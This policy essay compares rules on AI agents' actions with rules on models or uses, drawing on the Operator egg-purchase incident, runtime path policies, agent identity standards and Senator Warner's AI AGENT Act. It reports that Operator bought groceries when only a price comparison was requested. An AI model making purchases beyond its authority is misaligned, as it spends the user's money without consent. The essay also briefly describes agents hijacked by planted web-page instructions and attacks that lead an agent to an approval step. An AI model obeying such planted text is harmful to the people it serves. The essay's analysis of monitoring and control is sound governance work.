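# Regulating what AI agents do: rules on actions as an alternative to rules on models or uses

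## Three targets for AI rules and what changes when software acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as calling software tools or making purchases, with limited human supervision. Laws on artificial intelligence have mostly regulated either AI models, the trained programs at the core of such systems, or the settings in which people use them, such as hiring and medicine. Agents give lawmakers a reason to consider regulating actions as well. Rules on actions would cover what an agent may buy, sign or open while it is running, how it identifies itself, and what record it leaves. A bill before the United States Senate already contains rules of this kind. Whether they could be enough on their own depends on an older argument about what AI law should target, and on how that argument changes when software acts by itself.

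### From an instruction to a purchase

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator, an agent that OpenAI had recently released, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to his column, republished in the NZ Herald, Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus a tip, a priority fee and delivery charges. *Incident 1028*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, puts the total at $31.43 and notes that Fowler had requested only a price comparison.

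The model, which OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* calls Computer-Using Agent, takes in screenshots and chooses mouse and keyboard actions. Ordinary software, including a web browser, carries them out. A tool call is an agent's request to another program to do something. Operator's tool calls were clicks and keystrokes in a browser; other agents send requests straight to a payment service or an email program. The click that placed the order was technically no different from Operator's other tool calls. Without the browser and the saved card, the same model could have listed egg prices but not placed the order.

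The developer is the organisation that trains the model, in this case OpenAI. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, and the principal is the one on whose behalf it acts. Fowler was both deployer and principal. If a bank offers an agent to its customers, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal. Legal texts use these terms differently. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls the maker of an AI system its "provider" and whoever uses the system its "deployer". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls whoever uses the system the "user" and reserves "deployer" for firms between the maker and the user that adapt a model to a particular purpose. Someone who copies a duty from one text and a definition from the other can easily put the duty on the wrong company.

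### Models, uses and conduct

In May 2024, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a policy institute, set out the division that much of the American debate has since used. His post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, was a response to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had complained that rules based on "use" or "risk" sound friendly to markets but often reach further than rules on the technology. Ball thought Hammond had conflated two of the approaches to regulation, and he distinguished three.

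Under model-level regulation, the government oversees and approves the most advanced models. Under use-level regulation, the approach Ball saw the European Union taking, it writes rules for each use it can foresee, such as in classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation, which Ball prefers, starts from the fact that murder, theft and fraud are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. Legislators then amend existing law where AI makes new crimes possible or where the law is needlessly burdensome.

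MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, applied the scheme to American legislation the same month in *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Eighteen states had regulated conduct by clarifying that their laws on sexual images cover AI-generated ones. A New Jersey bill on automated hiring tools regulated a use. California's SB 1047, which would have put duties on the developers of very large models, was a clear example of a rule on models. The categories sometimes overlap in practice, and one Connecticut bill took all three approaches.

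Ball took his example from the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just demonstrated. In the demonstration, an OpenAI researcher showed the model his face through a phone camera and asked what he was feeling. The AI Act prohibits using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, though a teacher or manager may lawfully infer emotions from someone's face. Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing what a person may do, and he doubted that anyone could say whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools.

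The example shows how a use rule can cover a general-purpose product that nobody built for the forbidden purpose, but it is less convincing as proof that the rule is pointless. An employer can run software on every face in the building all day, which no manager could do by looking, and a legislator may reasonably treat the two as different acts. Hammond, replying under the post, agreed that the European approach was far too broad and said that this had been his point all along. He added that a preference for conduct rules does not affect the separate case for using computing power to identify the leading laboratories for oversight.

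### The case for regulating use

SB 1047 prompted the argument. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill as covering models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

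Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, had sent the bill's authors his objections that April. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) argued that a model is general-purpose software, like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, and that its creator cannot ensure nobody ever does harm with it. He warned that if the law made the creator liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would build such tools. He asked California to regulate applications instead, especially in fields where AI could do the most damage, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

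In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for rules on how people use AI. Matt Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups, so he speaks for companies that would bear the duties he opposes. He argues that legislators put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that carries internet traffic, or on the protocols behind websites and email, and instead held people accountable for how they used them. Similarly, if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and leaves the making of hammers alone. He also objects to the cost of compliance, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated regime and a start-up cannot. In February 2026, John deVadoss also argued in the magazine IEEE Spectrum for regulating use.

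Howard and Perault share a slogan but propose largely different policies. Howard wants new rules for risky fields, which are use rules in Ball's sense. Perault writes "use" in his title but mostly describes conduct rules, with prosecutors trained and funded to enforce existing law on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. Perault's approach has entered federal policy. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from Georgetown University, the framework that the White House published in March 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development or the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. The second restriction turns Ball's point about emotions into a limit on state power. Read literally, it could also block a state law capping what an agent may spend, since people may lawfully spend the money themselves.

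Both targets have been criticized. By July 2025, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan were arguing that use rules can burden AI development as badly as model rules, because the cost of compliance deters customers. They also thought model rules target the wrong thing. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when given more computing power to work through a question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred to regulate large AI companies themselves.

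Advocates of regulating use differ, but any alternative would have to preserve their aims. Howard uses his calculator example to defend the freedom to build general tools without answering in advance for everything people might do with them. He and Perault both want legal duties to apply where harm arises, in the hospital or the shop, and want whoever chose the harmful use to be held responsible.

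### Where agents strain the case

That last aim assumes that somebody chose the action. Fowler did not decide to buy the eggs, and OpenAI told him that Operator should have asked for his confirmation before any purchase. Reed and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. The human user keeps "goal autonomy", the power to say what the agent is for. The agent has "solution autonomy", the power to work out the means, revise them as new information comes in, and recruit other AI systems to help. A user may therefore approve every word of the goal and still be surprised by the means. Perault's hammer comparison works for a chatbot that drafts a fraudulent letter on request but fits Operator badly, because a hammer has no solution autonomy.

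The difficulty affects conduct rules too, because many of them depend on a person's state of mind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the United Kingdom, notes that liability in British law often depends on what people expected, knew or intended when they acted. Someone who deploys an agent may not know or intend what it will do, and may lack information that the agent has. The study lists the Computer Misuse Act and the Fraud Act among dozens of statutes with this problem, and favours one general principle of criminal liability for cases involving agents over a separate amendment to each statute.

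How much this matters depends on who is behind the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates operators who deploy an agent to do harm from operators who mean well. Conduct rules suit the first group, who intend the harm, provided the authorities can find them. The second group can cause harm without intending it. In one of the paper's examples, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. In another, a browsing agent reads an instruction that an attacker has planted on a web page and starts sending data to the attacker, so the wrongdoer is the attacker rather than the agent's operator.

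Defenders of use rules can fairly argue that the deployer chose to give an agent a login and a credit card and leave it unsupervised, and that the law could make deployers answer for their agents as employers answer for their staff. Reed and his co-authors take this argument seriously but think it is insufficient, because legal responsibility for human agents and for machines depends on which risks a person could foresee and what precautions that person took. Developers know how their models can fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may never have heard of those failures. Fowler could hardly have taken precautions against a weakness in Operator's confirmation step that OpenAI was still investigating. Legislators could impose liability without intent or fault, but that raises other difficulties.

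A second problem with use rules is that a general agent has no fixed use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines this problem under the AI Act. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system usually becomes high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Operator could book a restaurant, change a privacy setting or compare internet tariffs in the same week. None of these tasks is on the list, and the danger in each came from the accounts Fowler had opened to it. The paper argues that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, so they can grow after release without a matching increase in legal duties.

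The European Commission tried to close this gap with draft guidelines in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The remedy is sensible on its own terms, but it considerably weakens the case for use rules. The provider of a general tool would have to either restrict the tool or accept the heaviest duties for all of it, which is close to the outcome Howard wrote to California to avoid.

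### Rules for people and rules for agents

A conduct rule prohibits people from doing certain things, whatever technology they use. An action rule limits what an AI agent may do while it operates, and it can apply whether or not anyone intended the result. Someone must still be held responsible for a breach, since software cannot pay a fine. The two kinds of rule differ in what a regulator must prove. A prosecutor has to show dishonesty to convict a person of fraud, while an investigator needs only the limit and the receipt to show that an agent exceeded a spending limit.

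*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner, shows how such a rule can be worded. It covers a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, and lists what the agent itself shall or shall not do. The agent may not manage a user's purchases or accounts in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It must keep real-time records of its actions, and it may not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express permission. The provider, defined as whoever operates or offers the agent, whether or not that company trained the model, must take reasonable measures to keep the agent within these duties, and the Federal Trade Commission can remove it from a register or bring enforcement proceedings. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced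 the bill's introduction on 21 July.

Fowler's egg order would have clearly breached the first duty, whatever he or OpenAI intended, assuming the shop was large enough to count as a covered platform. But for enforcement, the draft attributes violations to the provider only where they form a "pattern or practice". A single unwanted order would therefore probably not lead to enforcement against the provider unless it had also neglected its own duty to take reasonable measures.

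Rules like these seem largely faithful to what Howard and Perault wanted. A ban on agents making purchases without approval does not regulate how models are trained, and it applies at the checkout, where the loss occurs. It departs from their third aim because it holds whoever runs or offers the agent responsible, even when that party chose nothing harmful. That departure may be justified, since often nobody chose the harm.

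How to comply is a harder question. One way is for another company to stop the transaction. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent told to find a shirt but not buy it. Today the retailer may see a valid access credential and complete the sale, because the restriction never leaves the agent's provider. If the order carried a signed record of the user's limits, the retailer could check it and refuse the sale, with no change to the model. The other way is to change the model. After the egg purchase, OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which "the model should default to asking for user input". A law that can be satisfied only in this way is in effect a demand on the developer, even if it is worded as a rule about actions. It remains unclear how much of what agents do a bank,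 a shop or a software gateway can check from outside. Where they can't check, the question is whether action rules can still preserve the freedom to build general tools or the law must regulate models as well.

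## Deciding which actions a rule covers

Before a bank, a shop or a software gateway can check an agent's actions, the law has to specify which actions need checking. An agent can take thousands of steps in a long task, and few of them matter to a legislator. When Operator clicked through two grocery sites, for example, only one click spent money. Drafters therefore have to start by choosing a trigger, the fact that brings an action under the rule. Recent proposals use a list of forbidden acts, a threshold of value or reversibility, the class of computer system the agent interacts with, or a requirement of human approval.

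### Four triggers

The simplest rule to write is one that lists the actions it covers. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes that EU contract law name transactions that no agent may conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include disposals of a company's core assets, structural corporate acts, and commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million depending on the sector. German commercial law already sets a similar limit for people, since a general commercial agent has no authority to sell the whole enterprise or its land. A list would give certainty to those dealing with an AI agent. For example, the buyer of a factory would know that an AI agent could not sell it alone, without having to ask about anyone's instructions.

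A list of covered actions leaves out harmful acts that its drafters did not foresee, and it misses harm from everyday acts. Nothing on Hacker and Holweg's list would stop an agent from buying unwanted eggs or emailing a patient's records to a stranger. Lists are also hard to agree on. Chinese regulators issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only users may make, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone, but they do not assign any acts to these groups.

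A threshold rule covers actions according to their consequences rather than by name. Money is the easiest consequence to measure, though an agent can get under a limit on single payments by splitting one purchase into several. A threshold can also use reversibility, which applies to harms that have no price. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, includes reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent's actions are, along with their scope and the agent's autonomy. A rule of this kind might let an agent move files to a recycle bin but not erase them. But reversibility often depends on facts outside the action. Deleting a database is reversible if someone kept a backup, and the tool call does not show whether anyone did. Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, so a strict rule on irreversible acts would cover every message an agent sends.

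Some drafters instead base coverage on the sectors or systems in which an agent acts. China's guidelines let regulators decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and impose filing, testing and recalls there, while office work and entertainment rely mostly on self-assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider's first task is to inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A regulator could use such an inventory to tell whether an agent can reach a bank's payment system or a power grid's controls, whatever its provider says it is for. This addresses Gardhouse and colleagues' complaint that an agent's risks often have little to do with its intended purpose. But a trigger based on systems treats reading a bank balance and emptying the account alike, and it misses harm done through systems too ordinary to list,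 such as email.

Human approval can in principle stop anything, including acts that no legislator thought of. In January 2026 Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, asked organisations to define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve. The drafter still has to say what makes a checkpoint significant, so a rule requiring approval needs one of the other triggers to determine when it applies. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that a large group of agents produces more requests than people can review properly, and that the violation may already have happened by the time a request arrives. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look innocent. A manager who sees only a polite email to a business contact will probably approve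 it, but whether that is a mistake depends on which files the agent opened beforehand.

### Rules on paths

The same gap weakens every trigger that looks at one action at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that rules should apply to the execution path, the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far in a task. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds software of the kind they recommend. Its value to a drafter is that it specifies exactly what information a rule needs. The authors write a policy, meaning a single rule, as a function:

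π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the agent's next step would violate the policy, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The function has four inputs:

- *A* is the agent's identity, together with the details its deployer has registered: its purpose, risk class, owner and tools. The details include a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which shows whether anyone has altered the agent since registration.
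- *P* is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each step. Software rarely needs to reread all of it. A few running values are usually enough, such as whether a person has approved anything and how sensitive the data has been.
- *s\** is the step the agent proposes to take next, with its input. It has no output yet because it has not happened, which is why the software can still prevent it.
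- *Σ* is a shared record of facts that a single agent's path may not contain, such as which other agents have opened which kinds of data.

The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later. For a legal rule, this repeatability matters more than the probabilities, which are less reliable than the notation suggests. Kyvvu's product treats its scores as a measure of how serious a concern is, and the company does not yet have the data to compare them with actual violations. Combining the scores also adds uncertainty. If three policies each give an email a score of 0.2, the paper's formula puts the chance that it violates at least one of them at 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. That is correct only if the three violations are independent, which is unlikely when all three policies score the same email. The authors expect most policies to depend on a yes-or-no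 question, such as whether a person has given approval, and a statute would do well to keep to such questions.

The notation also shows what weaker controls leave out. Fixed permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step proposed. The score is 0 if the step is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it is not. Such permissions do prevent actions, but they cannot take account of what the agent did before. A prompt, the written instructions an agent receives, is weaker still. Telling an agent never to email customer data makes the email less likely but cannot stop it if the agent proposes it anyway. A law that only required deployers to give their agents proper instructions would have the same weakness. The paper's abstract calls both fixed permissions and prompting special cases of the framework. Its formal section says, more accurately, that prompting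 is not one, because a prompt evaluates nothing.

### The confidential file

Suppose a company lets an agent read its files, summarise them and send email. An employee asks the agent for a briefing on a supplier. The agent opens a confidential file on the company's plan to buy that supplier, summarises it, and emails the summary to a contact at the supplier. The company grades data sensitivity from 0 to 5, and the file is a 4.

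Kaptein and colleagues give a policy for this situation that scores the agent's next step. If the step would send data outside the company, its score is the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered so far, divided by the maximum level on the scale. Otherwise the score is 0. Suppose the company blocks any step that scores above 0.5.

| Step | Score under fixed permissions | Highest sensitivity before the step | Score under the path rule |
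|---|---|---|---|
| Read the takeover file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarise it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Email the summary to the supplier | 0 | 4 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

Fixed permissions allow every step, because the company has authorised the agent to read, summarise and send. A filter that scans outgoing mail for account or identity numbers would find none in the summary. The path rule blocks the email because the agent has already opened the file. If the agent had emailed the supplier before opening the file, the same rule would correctly have allowed the message.

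Turning this into a legal rule raises several problems. The score depends on someone having graded the file, so a deployer that grades nothing will never break the rule. A statute would have to require grading or use categories that the law already defines, such as personal data. It would also have to define "outside", because if another company hosts the model that writes the summary, the confidential text leaves the deployer's company at the second step. The rule also covers too much, since after reading the file the agent could not email a restaurant to book a table.

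As the paper words it, this policy doesn't depend on whether a person has approved the email, so the score stays at 0.8 even after a manager approves it. A drafter who wants approval to release the message has to write that into the rule and say how long the approval lasts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) puts policies with such time limits in a separate class from those that depend only on whether something happened earlier.

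Path rules work better for prohibitions than for duties to do something afterwards. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's tool calls against written conditions. If the condition is that nobody gets a refund without prior approval, the software can halt the agent at the first unapproved refund. If the condition is that some response must follow, such as a notice to the customer, the software has no point at which to halt the agent, because the response might still come. It can record a breach only when the session ends, so a duty to notify needs a deadline.

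Some experimental evidence suggests that looking beyond single tools helps. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that writes a rule for each task from the user's request and limits the order and content of the agent's tool calls. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. On long office tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, against 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of path rules. The researchers designed those attacks around tools that the task required, which a list of tools has to allow. Sapien also checks details such as the recipient and the amount, so not all of the gain comes from tracking the sequence.

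### Two agents, half a path each

Now suppose the company divides the work between two agents. A research agent reads the takeover file and saves its summary in a shared folder. A correspondence agent, which has no access to confidential files, finds the summary and emails it to the supplier. If the software checks each agent's path separately, it scores every step 0, because the research agent sent no outside message and the correspondence agent read only an ungraded note.

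To stop the email, the shared record has to connect the two paths. When the research agent saves the summary, the record must give the new file the grade of the most sensitive thing that agent has read, which is 4. When the correspondence agent opens the summary, its highest level must also rise to 4. The email then scores 0.8, as it did before. Xiao and colleagues include a test for whether one agent has read data that another wrote. The rule on delegation in Senator Warner's draft bill would not cover this case, because the research agent passed on a document but no authority.

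Kaptein and colleagues discuss a harder version, in which a bank must keep its advisers and traders from sharing information. An advisory agent that has seen details of a pending deal delegates a task to a trading agent, and the answer may leave the advisory agent with information from both sides. The researchers propose that the delegating agent should at least inherit the highest sensitivity level and any information barriers from the agent that did the task. They regard what else should carry over as unsolved.

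The shared record also has to be current. In Kyvvu's product, updates can take a moment to reach every agent, and the paper acknowledges that the product may miss violations when many agents run at once. If the correspondence agent sends its email before the grade arrives, the rule treats the summary as an ordinary note. Making every agent wait for the latest record would prevent this but slow the work.

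The framework also works only within one organisation. If the correspondence agent belongs to an outside contractor, there is no shared record unless a law or contract requires one, and few companies would want a contractor to see a register of their secrets. A narrower duty could require agents to attach the grade to a document whenever they pass it on. Each company could then keep its own records, but this would only work if companies agreed on what the grades mean.

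### Does purpose come back in?

A defender of use rules could object that this is really a use rule, because whether an action is harmful depends on its purpose. Tiffany and colleagues give a good example, though their point is about engineering. Sending money is right if the user asked the agent to refund someone who paid them last week, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A rule fixed in advance must either allow the payment in both cases or forbid it in both. The takeover file raises the same problem, because an employee may ask an agent to summarise confidential notes and email them to an outside lawyer, which is the sequence the path rule blocks. Kaptein and colleagues even include the agent's registered purpose among the details a policy may depend on.

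Part of the answer is that "purpose" has two meanings here. A use rule applies to a category of activity, while Sapien compares an action with what one user asked for. That is closer to checking whether an employee had authority to act, and it does not require legislators to decide which requests are dangerous. The duty in Warner's draft to follow the user's directions works the same way. Sapien does not judge the request, so it would not block a scam email the user asked for, but ordinary fraud law covers that user.

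The law can also limit some acts whatever their purpose. A company may have excellent reasons to sell a factory, but requiring a person to sign the sale adds little work. The same reasoning applies to an agent erasing the only backup of a database, changing the settings of a power grid, or giving itself new permissions. These acts are rare in ordinary work, they can cause damage that is large or hard to undo, and asking a person first takes little effort by comparison. When acts meet all three conditions, the drafter can simply list them and ignore purpose.

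Rules can also restrict combinations of permissions. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026), the developer of a tool for monitoring agents, argued that permissions to read, export and delete data are harmless separately but together allow someone to steal it. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more basic question was why anyone had granted all three to one agent. A rule that no agent may both open confidential files and write to outsiders would have stopped the single agent in the takeover example without tracking its path. The rule would not have stopped the two agents, and it would have prevented the company's agent from writing to the company's auditors.

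The reply fails for acts that are common and usually harmless. Emailing a summary of the takeover file to the supplier could do serious harm, while emailing it to the company's lawyers is a normal part of the deal, yet the tool, the file and the grade are the same. A list of approved recipients for each file would separate the two cases, but whoever writes the list has to decide who needs the file and why, so the rule would again depend on purpose, as judged by the deployer. Small payments and routine searches of personal data raise a similar problem.

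An action rule fails more completely where the harm lies in what a text means or in the decision behind it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* excludes policies that depend on the meaning of free text from the kind of checking it studies. If an agent emails rejections to job applicants because of their age, a limit on sending email will not reveal the discrimination, because sending email is an ordinary action. An action rule can require a record of each rejection or a pause before it is sent, but the standard for judging the rejection has to come from discrimination law or from a use rule on hiring.

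## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

Whoever enforces a limit on an agent's actions has to know which agent is acting and for whom. A bank cannot apply a customer's limit on agent spending if it mistakes the agent for the customer, and a court cannot fine an unidentified operator. An agent identifier is a credential that tells others which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed using such identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to find out who uses agents and how. Engineers have since built parts of the systems needed, and Senator Warner's bill would require registration to use a new means of access to the largest online platforms.

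### Four facts about an agent

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know four things: which running copy of the agent sent it, who is responsible for that copy, what that person authorised it to do, and whether the authorisation is still valid. No single credential establishes all four. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes kinds of identity that people often confuse. A model's identity is its trained parameters, which thousands of agents may share. An agent's identity is its configuration, meaning its instructions, tools and credentials. A workload's identity identifies one running process on one machine. A delegated identity records what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do for them.

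The shop therefore learns almost nothing from the model's name about who sent the order, since an office manager and a fraudster can use the same model. Workload identity distinguishes between copies of the model, but it only lets the shop trace the order to a machine. The shop needs the delegated identity to trace the order to someone with legal standing.

Agents are harder to identify than people because they can be copied. Anyone with access to an agent's files and keys can run a second agent that looks identical from outside. Otsuka and colleagues think nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware.

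### From issue to revocation

When a traveller asks an agent to book a New York hotel for no more than $300 a night, the company running the agent first has to give that copy of the agent its own credential. SPIRE, a program that issues such credentials, inspects the process requesting one, including its user account, its software image and the cloud machine it runs on, and then issues a short-lived certificate. Another program on the same machine cannot get the same certificate just by requesting it.

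The agent obtains the traveller's authority separately. In a method from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, the agent sends an authorisation server its own credential and the traveller's token. The server returns a new token that names the agent and the traveller in separate fields. If the agent instead logs in with the traveller's password, the hotel cannot tell them apart. If the traveller is away from the computer, the server can send an approval request to their phone, though Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep pace with autonomous agents.

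Next the agent presents the token to the hotel. An ordinary access token works for anyone who copies it. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, describes a safer kind that requires the agent to sign each request with a private key. The signature covers the address, the time and a number the agent uses only once. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. The draft is unfinished, and in April 2026 its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

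The hotel's software then checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the permission covers a $280 room. It also has to decide whether to trust the issuer, which is hard if the hotel has never heard of it. The two companies may also describe permissions in different terms. Even a perfect check establishes only who is asking, so the credentials will still be valid if a planted instruction on a review site sends the agent to the wrong hotel.

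The agent may also pass on part of the job, for example by asking a taxi company's agent to arrange the ride from the airport. The second agent's authority should be narrower than the first's, perhaps one ride for up to $80, a rule engineers call scope attenuation. To enforce it, a payment service would have to trace the request through both agents back to the traveller and confirm that no step widened the permission. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for this. No widely deployed token carries a chain of delegation that others can verify, and software can't easily determine whether "local transport" is narrower than "travel bookings".

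Finally, the traveller cancels the trip at noon. If the agent holds a one-hour token and the hotel checks only the signature and the expiry time, the agent could keep booking until nearly one o'clock. The hotel could check the token with the issuer at every request, but that takes time and reveals to the issuer where the traveller is shopping. Another design keeps the real credentials in a vault and gives the agent only a reference to them, so cancelling the reference ends the agent's access. The cancellation must also reach the taxi agent, whose token may have come from a different issuer.

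Block, a payments company, runs this combination of standards in production, but most organisations are far behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% give agents shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and the rest let them use credentials made for people. When ten agents share a key, the receiving service treats them as one customer, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

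### Registration as an off-switch

Technical standards can show that a credential is genuine, but a stranger harmed by an agent also needs someone to sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares agents with corporations. A person with a claim against a company can look up its registered address for legal papers without having to track down its shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents trading with little supervision need a similar public record, which in most versions would link each agent to an accountable person or business. Private registries alone aren't enough, because their rules bind only their members.

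Hadfield treats the problem as still emerging, and says that in mid-2025 Operator could not buy groceries unless the user entered a name and card details. But Operator had bought eggs for Fowler with a saved card that February, which suggests that the problem already existed.

Hadfield also wants developers to register frontier models, the most advanced ones. In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers tell the government how large such a model is, what data and computing power went into it, how they have tested it, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. The government would keep the information confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test.

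Buyers would do much of the enforcing. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country, as do banks if they open an account for an unregistered company. Businesses that buy access to a model would likewise have to verify its registration, possibly at every request. If the government suspended a model's registration, customers would have to stop using the model, so suspension would work as an off-switch. Hadfield suggests using it when, for example, one developer reports a dangerous capability that others have not yet evaluated. If those who deal with agents had a similar duty, an agent that lost its registration would quickly lose its commercial value.

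Suspending a model would stop a hospital's scheduling assistant along with a fraudster's agent if both ran on it. The developer would also answer for what customers did, which is what Howard and Perault object to. Suspending one agent would affect only that agent and whoever relies on it. But Hadfield also expects that the law may withhold registration from agents that do not meet requirements on "how they must have been trained", and an agent registry with that condition would regulate developers too. Both kinds of suspension depend on a buyer or seller who obeys the law, so they would do little about an agent that breaks into a computer.

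### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, as its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it that month. The discussion draft that Warner's office (2026) released for comment on 29 June sets out the thresholds and deadlines. The law firm's account of the introduced bill agrees with the draft on delegation, platform access, registration, certification and the duties of agents. One deadline in the draft was still in square brackets, so drafters borrowing the wording should take it from the introduced text.

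Senator Warner's draft bill is mainly about competition. It would give users of large online platforms the right to bring their own agent. The Tech Policy Press article *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* traces the idea to the Carterfone decision of 1968, which let American telephone customers attach their own devices to the network. A platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The definition would cover social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services, but not hospitals, small shops or companies' internal systems.

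These platforms would have to maintain an interface through which agents can act "on the same terms as a user". They could charge for heavy traffic in proportion to its cost. They could also set security standards, which they would file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for publication. A platform that blocked an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal.

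In return, every provider must register with the FTC before its agents use the interface. Senator Mark Warner's office writes in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that registration is meant to keep out malicious software that poses as helpful, like the quiz app through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. But the FTC may accept a provider's own self-attestation at first, and it or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not require providers to wait for the result before their agents gain access, so a malicious app could collect data for about six months.

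If an approved body certifies a provider, the provider is presumed to comply unless the FTC rebuts this with evidence. The body cannot belong to any single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. A body that earned a third of its income from each of three providers would still qualify, although it would have a strong financial reason not to fail any of them.

An agent must follow the user's directions, act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", and protect the user's data. It may not put its own interests before the user's, cause the user foreseeable harm, or use the data for advertising or profiling. Users cannot waive these duties. The agent must show users its records on request, except those the user has told it to delete. That exception protects privacy, but it would also let a dishonest user erase evidence of fraud.

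The ban on delegating without the user's permission is less clear. It covers transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", and whoever receives the authority takes on the same duties. If the last four words apply to the whole phrase, a provider could divide a task among a thousand of its own agents without asking. If they apply only to the last item, each handover to those agents would need permission. A drafter should state which reading is meant, because a provider can lose track of its own agents as easily as of someone else's.

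Users may withdraw the authority they gave an agent, and the FTC must ensure that they have an easy way to do so and to notify the platform. A platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered or that repeatedly facilitates fraud. One clause appears to let the FTC deregister a provider after a single violation by an agent. This fits poorly with the "pattern or practice" clause, and the guide from Senator Mark Warner's office mentions "repeat violations". When the FTC sets a fine, it counts each affected user as a separate violation.

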